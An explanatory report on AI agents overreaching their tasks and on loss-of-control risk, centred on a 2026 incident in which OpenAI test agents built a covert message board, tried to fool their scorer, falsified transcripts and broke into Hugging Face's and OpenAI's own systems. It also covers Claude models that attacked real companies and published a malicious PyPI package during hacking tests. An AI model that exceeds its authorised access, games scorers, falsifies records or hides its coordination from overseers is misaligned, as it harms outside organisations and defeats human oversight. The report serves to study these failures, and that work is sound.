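# Could AI agents that overreach on assigned tasks cause a real loss of control?

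## What is task overreach, and what would loss of control mean?

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. Companies use agents to write and repair software, run experiments, look for security flaws and handle email or purchases. Agents sometimes overreach, which means they pursue an assigned task through actions or aims that the people who set it did not authorise and would not want. For example, they may use access nobody gave them or cheat on the check that decides whether the work is done. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers have since argued about whether such behaviour could grow until people can no longer stop or correct the agents involved.

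### How an agent gets its task and its reward

A person usually gives an agent its task in ordinary language, in anything from one sentence to a page of rules. The agent then works in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes its next request. The tools can be mundane. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives reading an email, transferring funds and deleting a file as examples. Before and between requests, the model often writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, which gives people a first, imperfect view of why the agent acted as it did.

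The person assigning a task seldom lists what is off limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent therefore has to infer the limits from context. One of the paper's test cases is a folder of five files and a casual request to tidy it up. Two of the files are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth looks like an old leftover but holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four agent products in the test deleted the fifth file, though they had no instruction either to delete it or to keep it.

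Developers often run agents in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep an agent away from outside systems. A coding sandbox might hold a copy of the program, a command line and no internet connection. When the agent finishes, a program or model called a scorer checks whether it has passed. For software, the scorer is usually a set of tests, which are short programs that run the repaired code and compare its output with the right answer.

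Scorers are also used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a scorer marks each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. This method has worked best where a machine can check the result, as with code and mathematics. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) notes that test-based rewards depend only on the final state of the code, so they can confirm that a repair passes the tests but not that the agent produced it legitimately. An unnoticed cheat gets the same reward as an honest repair, so training strengthens it too. It is uncertain whether the model then learns a collection of habits that happen to score well or learns to reason about reward itself, a possibility that *Physics of RL* explores with a toy mathematical model. Researchers use the term "fitness-seeking" for the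 wider family of motives centred on doing well in training, evaluation or selection.

### One task, three degrees of overreach

Suppose a company has a billing program, and three of its forty tests fail because the program rounds some invoices wrongly. Someone tells an agent to make the failing tests pass. The agent works in a sandbox, and the scorer runs all forty tests when it finishes. The company expects the agent to fix the rounding error and stop.

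The fault might instead be in a file that the agent may read but not change. A careful agent would report this and ask. An overreaching one finds a colleague's password in a nearby folder, uses it to unlock the file, and fixes the rounding. The invoices are now correct and the company has the program it wanted, but the agent used a method the company would have forbidden. This is a case of *unauthorised means*. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) builds two of its three test scenarios around almost this situation, one with a colleague's valid credential within reach and one with a locked file. It also cites a case from real use that OpenAI reported about its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The model copied access tokens to another machine to restart a stalled job, when the user had asked only that the job be kept alive.

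In a second version, the agent never fixes the rounding. It edits the three tests to accept the wrong invoices, or it makes the program recognise the test invoices and return the expected sums. All forty tests pass, but customers get wrong bills. The agent has pursued the score instead of a working program, which is a *distorted goal*. This behaviour is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The agent has still obeyed the literal instruction, because the person said to make the tests pass. People who build scorers expect this. The benchmark in *Multi-step SWE* (2026) runs the agent's code under an account that cannot write to the file holding the reward, and it grades some tasks on altered versions of public tests, whose answers the agent has never seen.

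The third version starts when the agent works out that the same scorer will grade its next task and other agents' tasks too. It looks for lasting access to the scorer's machine and leaves instructions where other agents will find them. Rounding invoices requires none of this, so the agent now has a *growing goal*, one that reaches beyond the task. The Hugging Face attack was somewhat similar. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned channel, and that agents coordinated efforts lasting days to trick the scorer.

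These categories are this report's own, and researchers divide the field differently. Lim and Neo use "overeagerness" for agents that go too far while trying to achieve the user's goals, a definition that covers little beyond unauthorised means. Qu and colleagues treat reward hacking as a separate problem. They call an action overeager if the request did not authorise it, even implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a place marked in advance as sensitive. Merely considering such an action does not count. Yan uses "overreach" for actions outside the assigned task.

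The degrees differ in when the behaviour stops, not in how much harm it does. An agent with no distorted goal could still delete the only copy of a live system's credentials, which could do far more harm than a doctored test. An agent that borrowed a password to fix the invoices has no further use for it once the invoices are right, and an agent aiming for forty passes is finished when it has them. A growing goal has no such stopping point. The degrees are also hard to tell apart from the outside. An agent that breaks into the scorer's machine might be seeking an error message that would help it fix the program, a passing mark, or a lasting foothold, and the break-in would look much the same in each case.

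### Scheming, misuse and plain error

Scheming means hiding misaligned aims from people in order to pursue them over the long term. The agent that edits the tests and keeps quiet about it has deceived someone, but the deception may have no purpose beyond that task. A scheming agent would have an aim that outlasts the task, and it might do honest work for months to avoid suspicion. The growing goal comes closest to scheming. If the billing agent began to conceal its foothold from one task to the next, it would fit the definition in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). That study, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals under an appearance of alignment.

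Misuse differs from overreach because a person wants the harm, whereas everyone in the billing example made a harmless request. If a thief tells an agent to steal the password, the agent is following orders. Much the same is true when an attacker plants instructions in a web page that the agent will read.

Plain error comes from a lack of skill or information, as when an agent misreads a folder's name and deletes the wrong one. Qu and colleagues treat error as a problem of capability and overreach as a problem of authorisation, so an overreaching agent can complete its assigned task and still do damage along the way. Greater skill should prevent most plain errors, but it won't necessarily prevent overreach, and it may let an agent find routes that a weaker one would miss. Some cases involve both. An agent that mistakes a live database for a practice copy, and handles it less carefully as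 a result, has made a factual error about what it was allowed to touch.

### Loss of control by degrees

Loss of control is a state in which people cannot stop or correct an AI system, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. Official definitions vary. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report defines it as systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Read literally, the European wording covers an agent that cheats on its tests, since the user could not reliably direct it. The report's wording excludes that agent because the user can easily regain control.

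In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to settle what loss of control means by looking at how other writers describe it. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate their financial cost. They placed each scenario by severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is both to keep the system from doing more and to halt the harmful process it has already started. This produced three categories.

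| Category | What it covers | Boundary | The billing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | Losses below about $1.4 billion | All three versions told above, if someone can change the password, restore the tests and shut the sandbox |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost | From about $1.4 billion up to existential catastrophe | Copies of the agent hold working access across many firms' payment systems, and stopping them means taking those systems offline |
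| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction | Existential catastrophe | Nothing in the example leads this far |

Stix and colleagues took the lower boundary from a 2011 United States government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and adjusted the figure for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell under bounded loss of control and four under strict. The least expensive scenario cost $30 billion. Since none fell under deviation, Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control. That excludes real cases such as an agent that deleted a company's database against instructions, and OpenAI's Operator, which bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

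Stix and colleagues use the same estimate of economic loss to measure both severity and persistence, so their chart cannot separate a ruinously costly accident that ends within the hour from a low-cost one that nobody can end. This weakness matters for overreach. Suppose agents kept a rogue deployment going inside a company for a year, running on their own without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them, and did almost no damage. Judged by cost, this would be a deviation, but if the company could not remove the agents, most people would say it had lost control of them. Stix and colleagues partly allow for this by warning that loss of control can develop gradually without people noticing, and that some contained deviations may be early signs of worse. The definition at the start of this discussion depends instead on whether people can stop and correct the system, regardless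 of the economic loss so far.

The word "bounded" can also mislead. In the debate over overreach, a "bounded failure" is the milder outcome, which may do serious harm but ends or can be ended, leaving people in control. Apollo uses "bounded loss of control" for a much more serious outcome, with losses in the billions and a system that people struggle to contain.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues grade warning signs instead of outcomes. Their scale runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, where corrective measures no longer work and harm is widespread. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research settings, and Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed the Hugging Face attack and two other sets of incidents from that summer at Level 2.

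### An older argument and the present disagreement

The idea that a harmless task could give a machine reasons to resist people is older than today's agents. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone deliberately counteracted the tendency. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, illustrated this with a robot whose goal is to play good chess, which has a reason to stay on because it can't play when it is off. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the general claim instrumental convergence. Staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged and gathering resources all help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even a modest goal may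 not prevent this. An agent built to make 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to check the count repeatedly, as long as it had nothing better to do and checking had no downside. That condition matters a lot, and Bostrom grants that the effort may not be worthwhile for agents that can't easily acquire resources or that have rivals of similar power. An essay at Human Progress objects more broadly that the thesis treats machines too much like evolved animals, when properly designed systems have conditional goals under outside control. The argument applies only weakly to the billing agent if its goal really does end when the tests pass, but somewhat more if training has left the agent with an interest in scores generally.

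Escalation means that one episode of overreach grows in scale, duration or resistance to correction until it becomes loss of control. People who fear escalation base their concern mainly on the trend. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Platformer, wrote that the Hugging Face incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by way of a takeover of the AI company itself. Cotra argues that after another jump of similar size in the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition of their goals and their deceptiveness, the agents could try very hard to maintain a covert and lasting rogue deployment inside the company.

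People who hold the opposing view expect bounded failures. An agent that wants a passing score has little use for power once it has the score, its tricks leave traces, and people still own the machines, the passwords and the training process. The Institute for Security and Technology wants policymakers to take the summer's incidents seriously, but it also judged that the agents were trying to complete the task at hand, or appear to, rather than pursue a broader goal. The two sides disagree about whether agents' growing goals will outlast the tasks that produced them, and whether agents with such goals could stay hidden or hold out long enough that stopping them becomes very expensive.

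## What happened in the attack on Hugging Face?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers between 10 and 13 July 2026, but the behaviour that led to the attack had begun about two months earlier. Most of what the public knows comes from two accounts published on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is the investigation by Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. (Cotra is the researcher who saw the incident as more than halfway to a takeover.) The accounts largely agree on the order of events but disagree about what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face and whether any agent managed to falsify OpenAI's records.

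### The first message boards

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes that it means to keep apart, but the sandboxes shared an internal store of software packages so that agents could install software. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a task that was unintentionally impossible, because it relied on online files and the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to get online by breaking into the package store. It failed, but the attempt happened to leave a file there. Four days later, another agent lacked a protein database file that its task required. It reasoned that some other agent might have the file and left a note in the store asking for it. Within a day, other agents had found such notes and begun to add their own. They could do so without breaking in because OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the store.

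OpenAI staff saw parts of this as it happened. In late May, about the time agents first used the store to reach the internet without permission, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board. On 26 June, agents in a security test gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and the people who investigated found that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) refers to this alert.

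On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the store and it went down. This time responders found that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a new store, which erased the board. Testing resumed on 7 July. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), which covers a talk by OpenAI executives at the Black Hat security conference, reports that OpenAI discovered the messages and shut the operation down. But according to OpenAI's later account, the leaders in charge of incident response fixed a security hole without realising at the time that the board existed, that agents had been using the store to work together, or why communication between agents was significant.

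### An impossible test and a call for help

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives the agent a target program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of hidden data that proves it got in. The agent is told that any other route counts as a failure. To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block dangerous hacking in its products. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks.

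From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate, and part of its training took place while the earlier message boards were in use.

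On 8 July, an agent named PHASEONE10841 noticed that it could add entries to the rebuilt store, and at first it only tested whether this might help it cheat. About seven hours later, it had concluded that the flaw it was supposed to use could never reveal the flag. It had also noticed that many other agents were using the store, and realised that its entries could carry messages to them. At around 23:00 UTC it posted a request for ideas, which Greenblatt treats as the start of the main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

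A rough management structure soon formed on the board. PHASEONE10841 handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much bigger budget, which sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. When the investigators picked 30 agents at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the newer agent. Agents reserved jobs, called for pauses and vetoed one another's plans. By 13 July some were signing their messages cryptographically, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name. The system didn't always work well. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came.

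### Why agents that had the answers kept going

Within hours of the first call for help, the agents could produce the flag for any task. One had worked out how the test generated its flags, and another had confirmed the method against a real flag. Submitting flags produced this way would have earned full marks.

The agents held back because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check the transcript of each run (the record of the agent's reasoning and actions) and fail any agent that had got its flag dishonestly. OpenAI had set up no such check, but the mistake changed the agents' goal. An agent with an impossible task could not earn its flag honestly, so it had to make a dishonest one look honest. If the flag had already appeared in its transcript, it also had to remove the evidence. Agents in this position called themselves "poisoned".

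Over the next two days, groups of agents tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, falsify the transcripts and tamper with the scoring. They could not see how the scorer worked, so they were guessing, and the check they were trying to fool did not exist. Developers store test data on Hugging Face, so the agents attacked that company to look for private records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer reached its verdicts.

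In the billing example, the agent with a distorted goal edits three tests and stops. In this attack, the same kind of goal kept producing new sub-tasks because the agents couldn't confirm that any trick would get past the scorer they imagined. They also looked for something that would work for everyone on the board, not just a way to pass one task, which made their goal somewhat closer to a growing goal.

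### Four days in July

On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 asked whether anyone had credentials for Hugging Face. The next morning an agent with the handle 38148c found some that users had accidentally exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Greenblatt mentions two working credentials, while OpenAI mentions fourteen. For the rest of that day the agents mostly tried to open accounts and asked for access to private datasets. A few of them got access.

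At about 04:40 on 11 July, the agent 38148c found a flaw that exposed private data on a Hugging Face server. Another agent confirmed it, and hundreds abandoned their other projects to join in. Greenblatt counts 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them took part, though some perhaps only briefly, and about 700 agents took part in total. That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on one of the servers. Less than 13 hours later, according to OpenAI, the agents had gained administrator-level access across several groups of Hugging Face machines.

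At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. By then, all eleven agents that the investigators ranked as the attack's main coordinators were no longer running. Greenblatt's team suspects that an outside process killed the runs, because the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline, but does not know what that process was. The halt was probably not a response to the attack, since OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July. Because of the halt, nobody can tell from this episode how far the agents would have got with their coordinators still running, or whether they would have stopped by themselves once they knew how the scorer worked.

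The remaining agents continued for more than a day. They downloaded a private dataset for a related hacking test and copied four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. One proposed a change to the company's code under a harmless-looking title, but the change never became part of its software. On 13 July Hugging Face cut off their access. The reactions investigators found were mild. One agent guessed that the server was overloaded and decided to wait, and another told the board that its credential no longer worked.

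### The break-in at OpenAI

On 16 July, Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an attack that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out from start to finish. The company had reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, but it did not know whose agents they were or which model they ran on. It had first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. It had then switched to an openly available model on its own machines. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer concerned about its own data.

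A second break-in revealed the connection. On 13 July, agents had again gained administrator rights over OpenAI's package store and left keys and code in it. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's upcoming model Astra, found this material and used it to regain control of the store. That day, agents also broke out of the store onto its host machine, then entered OpenAI's cloud systems. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and set up connections that may have exposed part of the company's research systems to the internet. An alert went off at 12:03 UTC. At 17:34, an agent solved its assigned task in the intended way, and staff began stopping the runs three minutes later.

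This did not require any agent to keep running from 13 to 19 July, because the keys and code were still there and agents built on another model could use them. This is a modest form of persistence, but it means that stopping every run would not have been enough to fix the problem.

On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day. Its responders removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas agents had used for messages. By 23 July OpenAI had reports that every run of the research model's family was shut down, but it later found one more version in use and shut that down on 29 July.

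### The damage

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained credentials for its cloud services, private network, code and internal messaging. They also copied some private data onto public pages, in at least one case after encrypting it. During the attack, they used a machine belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and a user's account at another service that OpenAI has not named. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

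Hugging Face found no evidence that the attackers had tampered with the public models, datasets or applications on its platform, and verified that the software it publishes was clean. Many developers download models from Hugging Face, so tampering there could have spread the harm much further. When it published its account, the company was still checking whether the attack had affected partner or customer data.

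Neither company's account puts a figure on the damage, and nothing in either suggests losses close to the $1.4 billion at which Stix and colleagues start to call an incident a loss of control. Another possible test is whether people could stop the agents. Hugging Face shut them out about two days after the agents first ran commands on its servers, and OpenAI began stopping the later runs within six hours of the alert on 19 July. However, OpenAI had gone for weeks without recognising that anything needed to be stopped.

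### What the agents wrote about their reasons

Greenblatt's team had AI agents read the reasoning of the 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July, and label every motive they found. Most attackers had several motives.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting access to the scorer, its code or information about it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other runs, in a private dataset | 89 |
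| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent, or dividing up the work | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. When limited to one main motive per agent, the analysis labeled about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or records. OpenAI gives more weight to the second motive and describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions. The difference matters for escalation because an agent that wants an answer is finished once it has one, whereas a reliable way of fooling scorers would be useful in every later task. The scorer seems better supported as the main motive, because the agents could already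 produce the flags and many were sure that their tasks had no legitimate solution. However, the investigators warn that the two motives were often hard to separate, since an agent might want records of other runs for either purpose.

The 66 agents with a broader interest in infrastructure and credentials come closest to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, since these help with almost any goal. Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help them and hoped to find something worth sharing. But this interest seems to have had limits. PHASEONE10841's successor hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the machines that ran the test. When its helpers found no connection, it appeared to lose interest in the attack, although this may only be because its run ended soon afterwards.

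Only 21 agents joined partly to help others, but elsewhere on the board agents took large risks for the group. Some experiments on the scorer or the target program could crash an agent's run or ruin its chance of passing, so the organisers recruited agents with little budget left to run them. One agreed after another agent asked whether it accepted "permadeath". Another tried to put its experiment off for two hours, until a third agent argued that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. An agent with a very large budget left also gave in, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero."

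That last remark suggests that the volunteers' sacrifice may have been smaller than it looked. Several of them thought they were poisoned and expected to fail anyway, so they believed they had little to lose. One agent that still expected to pass had come up with one of the riskier experiments, but it called off its own attempt minutes before submitting its work because it judged the risk to its result too great. On the other hand, the investigators saw no sign of agents trying to free-ride on others' work, and many agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks.

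The agents knew that Hugging Face was off limits. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it." In the transcripts they examined for this, Greenblatt's team found no agent that thought the attack was part of the assignment. They report that one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It chose not to for ethical reasons, but continued with the rest of the attack.

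One agent realised that it could send email from a machine the group had broken into, and considered politely asking the owner of a private dataset for access. It asked the board for consent first. Another agent, 38148c, vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access, and the first agent complied. 38148c had some limit on its behaviour that ruled out emailing a researcher but permitted breaking into a company, since it was apparently the same agent that had posted the exposed credentials and found the flaw in Hugging Face's server.

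A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, and none that did. One dismissed the idea because reporting was not its task, and others saw no obvious person to tell and did not look for one. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead. One agent that came across a private key in the logs posted that the problem urgently needed to be contained.

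### Falsified records

At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, or close to half under looser criteria. Greenblatt's team found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had succeeded in replacing a real command or result with a false one. All of these alterations were small, obvious tests. The agents also wanted to erase earlier entries, but the investigators found no case in which they succeeded before 13 July.

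OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But the transcripts it gave the investigators contained false entries. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim unless its graders and monitors use a different record, and neither account settles whether they do.

Both accounts agree that the agents were mainly trying to deceive the automated scorer. Signs that they were hiding from people were rare and fairly weak, such as the harmless title on the proposed change to Hugging Face's code. The agents also wrote openly about cheating in their chains of thought, and it is unclear why they expected the scorer to ignore those passages. This openness lets outsiders say a lot about the agents' motives, and it is also evidence that the agents were not scheming in the full sense. However, skilful falsification would be hard to find. The investigators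 think they would have seen some intermediate cases if agents had got that far, but they cannot rule it out, particularly for the days after 13 July, when agents had deeper access to OpenAI's systems.

### How far the investigation reaches

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. By their second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which turned out to cover only around 30% of the relevant activity. The final set of about 1,300 covered a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board. The investigators could not run experiments on the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

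Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so the investigators left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The model made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. It failed to make clear that the misleading change to Hugging Face's code was deceptive. Greenblatt's team did not catch the model lying to them, but could not rule it out. Its bias may have made the agents in the transcripts look more honest than they were, and may also have made their cooperation look more impressive.

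OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the investigators' report before publication. The private version contained more than a hundred verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty of them, and the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. They say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they considered whether their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their judgement calls.

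OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted the narrow range of dates, and Greenblatt's team looked at almost nothing from before 7 July. The training runs in May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems by 19 July were out of scope, so the public has only OpenAI's account of them. The investigators also did not examine how training produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The last omission matters most for judging whether such an episode could escalate.

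### OpenAI's explanation and California's lawsuit

OpenAI calls the attack an outlier that arose from an unexpected combination of impossible tasks, models trained to persist, and messages that drew agents away from their assigned goals. The figures support the point about impossible tasks. The 198 tasks that no model had solved make up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among them. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they had to work on a task. OpenAI also says that its customers' products have protections that these test runs lacked, and that the monitoring it has since introduced would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach.

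The word "outlier" is harder to accept. In May, agents given impossible tasks had already tried to break out and left notes for one another, and those tasks involved spreadsheets and protein data, not hacking. On 19 July, a different model continued from where the first had stopped. OpenAI's review also found that cheating had become more common over the training runs behind the research model. The July attack may have required a rare coincidence to reach its scale, but the behaviors that contributed to it had been appearing separately for weeks.

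Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) accuses the company of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". According to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a coalition of states had written a letter earlier that month, and OpenAI had said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

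California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He argues that this makes OpenAI a "public nuisance" under state law, and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The timeline gives that claim some support, because by 5 July OpenAI's staff had seen the message board and evidence that agents had taken over the package store. It is less clear that anyone could have foreseen an attack by hundreds of agents on an outside company.

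Bonta described the attack as one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the company takes misalignment seriously and that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

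## What do other incidents show, and how common is overreach?

OpenAI's claim that other developers face the same problem has some support. By mid-August 2026, Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had each disclosed that agents had acted against real organisations on the internet during tests. None of these incidents was nearly as large as the Hugging Face attack. But they involved other models and other limits, and in most of them the agent worked alone, so a shared message board can't explain those cases.

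### Claude Mythos 5 and the malicious package

Anthropic has described four incidents, all from capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking tests like ExploitGym. In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5's task was to hack a fictional company. Its prompt stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet connected. The prompt did not list the systems the agent was allowed to touch, so its only boundaries were that false statement and whatever it could infer about what such a test would permit.

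The model got online within about thirty actions, using credentials it found in the test. It soon decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, because it expected its fictional target to install the package. It then spent more than a thousand actions trying to get a PyPI account. It tried many email providers, searched for a phone number to register with, and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number.

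Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One system leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The run timed out while the model was preparing another package.

In this incident, the model used unauthorised means to pursue the flag. It looked for money and a phone number for that purpose, and Anthropic found no sign of a further goal, though the search resembles the resource-gathering that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

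### Biased reasoning and recklessness

On 30 July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that the internet around it was simulated, and the company had largely taken this at face value. It has since withdrawn that reading because of what it found in experiments on the transcript.

In one experiment, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, without the history of the run. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. In about 1% of its actions during the run, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real.

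Anthropic also replayed the run from just before the model committed to the package, with the evidence edited. When there were stronger signs of a real system, the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside its sandbox in roughly 45% of replays regardless of the evidence. Adding an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

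Anthropic concludes that the model showed biased reasoning, meaning that it interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, meaning that it was willing to keep working at the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic acknowledges that the replays start in the middle of a run that had already gone wrong, so the model may partly be continuing a pattern it sees in its own history. Differences between the versions of a replay are therefore more reliable than any single percentage. There was also some evidence, from tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, that Mythos 5 sometimes registered a system as real while writing that it was simulated. These tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats this evidence as weak.

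The result that matters most for escalation is that a reminder about scope lost much of its effect within three turns. Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when this message was the last thing it had read, but it stopped in only 40% when the message came three turns earlier. Each run in Anthropic's incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so if instructions usually weaken this fast, one given at the start would have little effect by the time the agent needed it.

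### Four related cases from faulty tests

OpenAI (2026) reported a similar incident on 4 August, from tests that the security company Irregular was running on OpenAI's models. In this case and Anthropic's other three, the agents had again been told something false about the internet.

| Agent | Task | Boundary | What it did | How it ended | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Retrieve a flag from a fictional company | Told it had no internet access | Attacked a real company with a similar name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Anthropic found the runs later in a search of its logs | Unauthorised means, close to plain error |
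| Anthropic's internal research model | Retrieve a flag from a machine that the test shut down after 24 hours | Told it had no internet access | Looked for the missing machine and broke into unrelated systems nearby | The model recognised a real company's name and stopped | Unauthorised means |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Retrieve a flag | Told it had no internet access | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic found the run about seven months later | Unauthorised means |
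| An OpenAI model | Find hidden information in a simulated environment | Told it had no internet access | Broke into a real website that shared the fictional target's name | Irregular paused the tests and informed OpenAI | Unauthorised means, close to plain error |

Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because the names matched and the test network could reach it. When Anthropic replayed the runs with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

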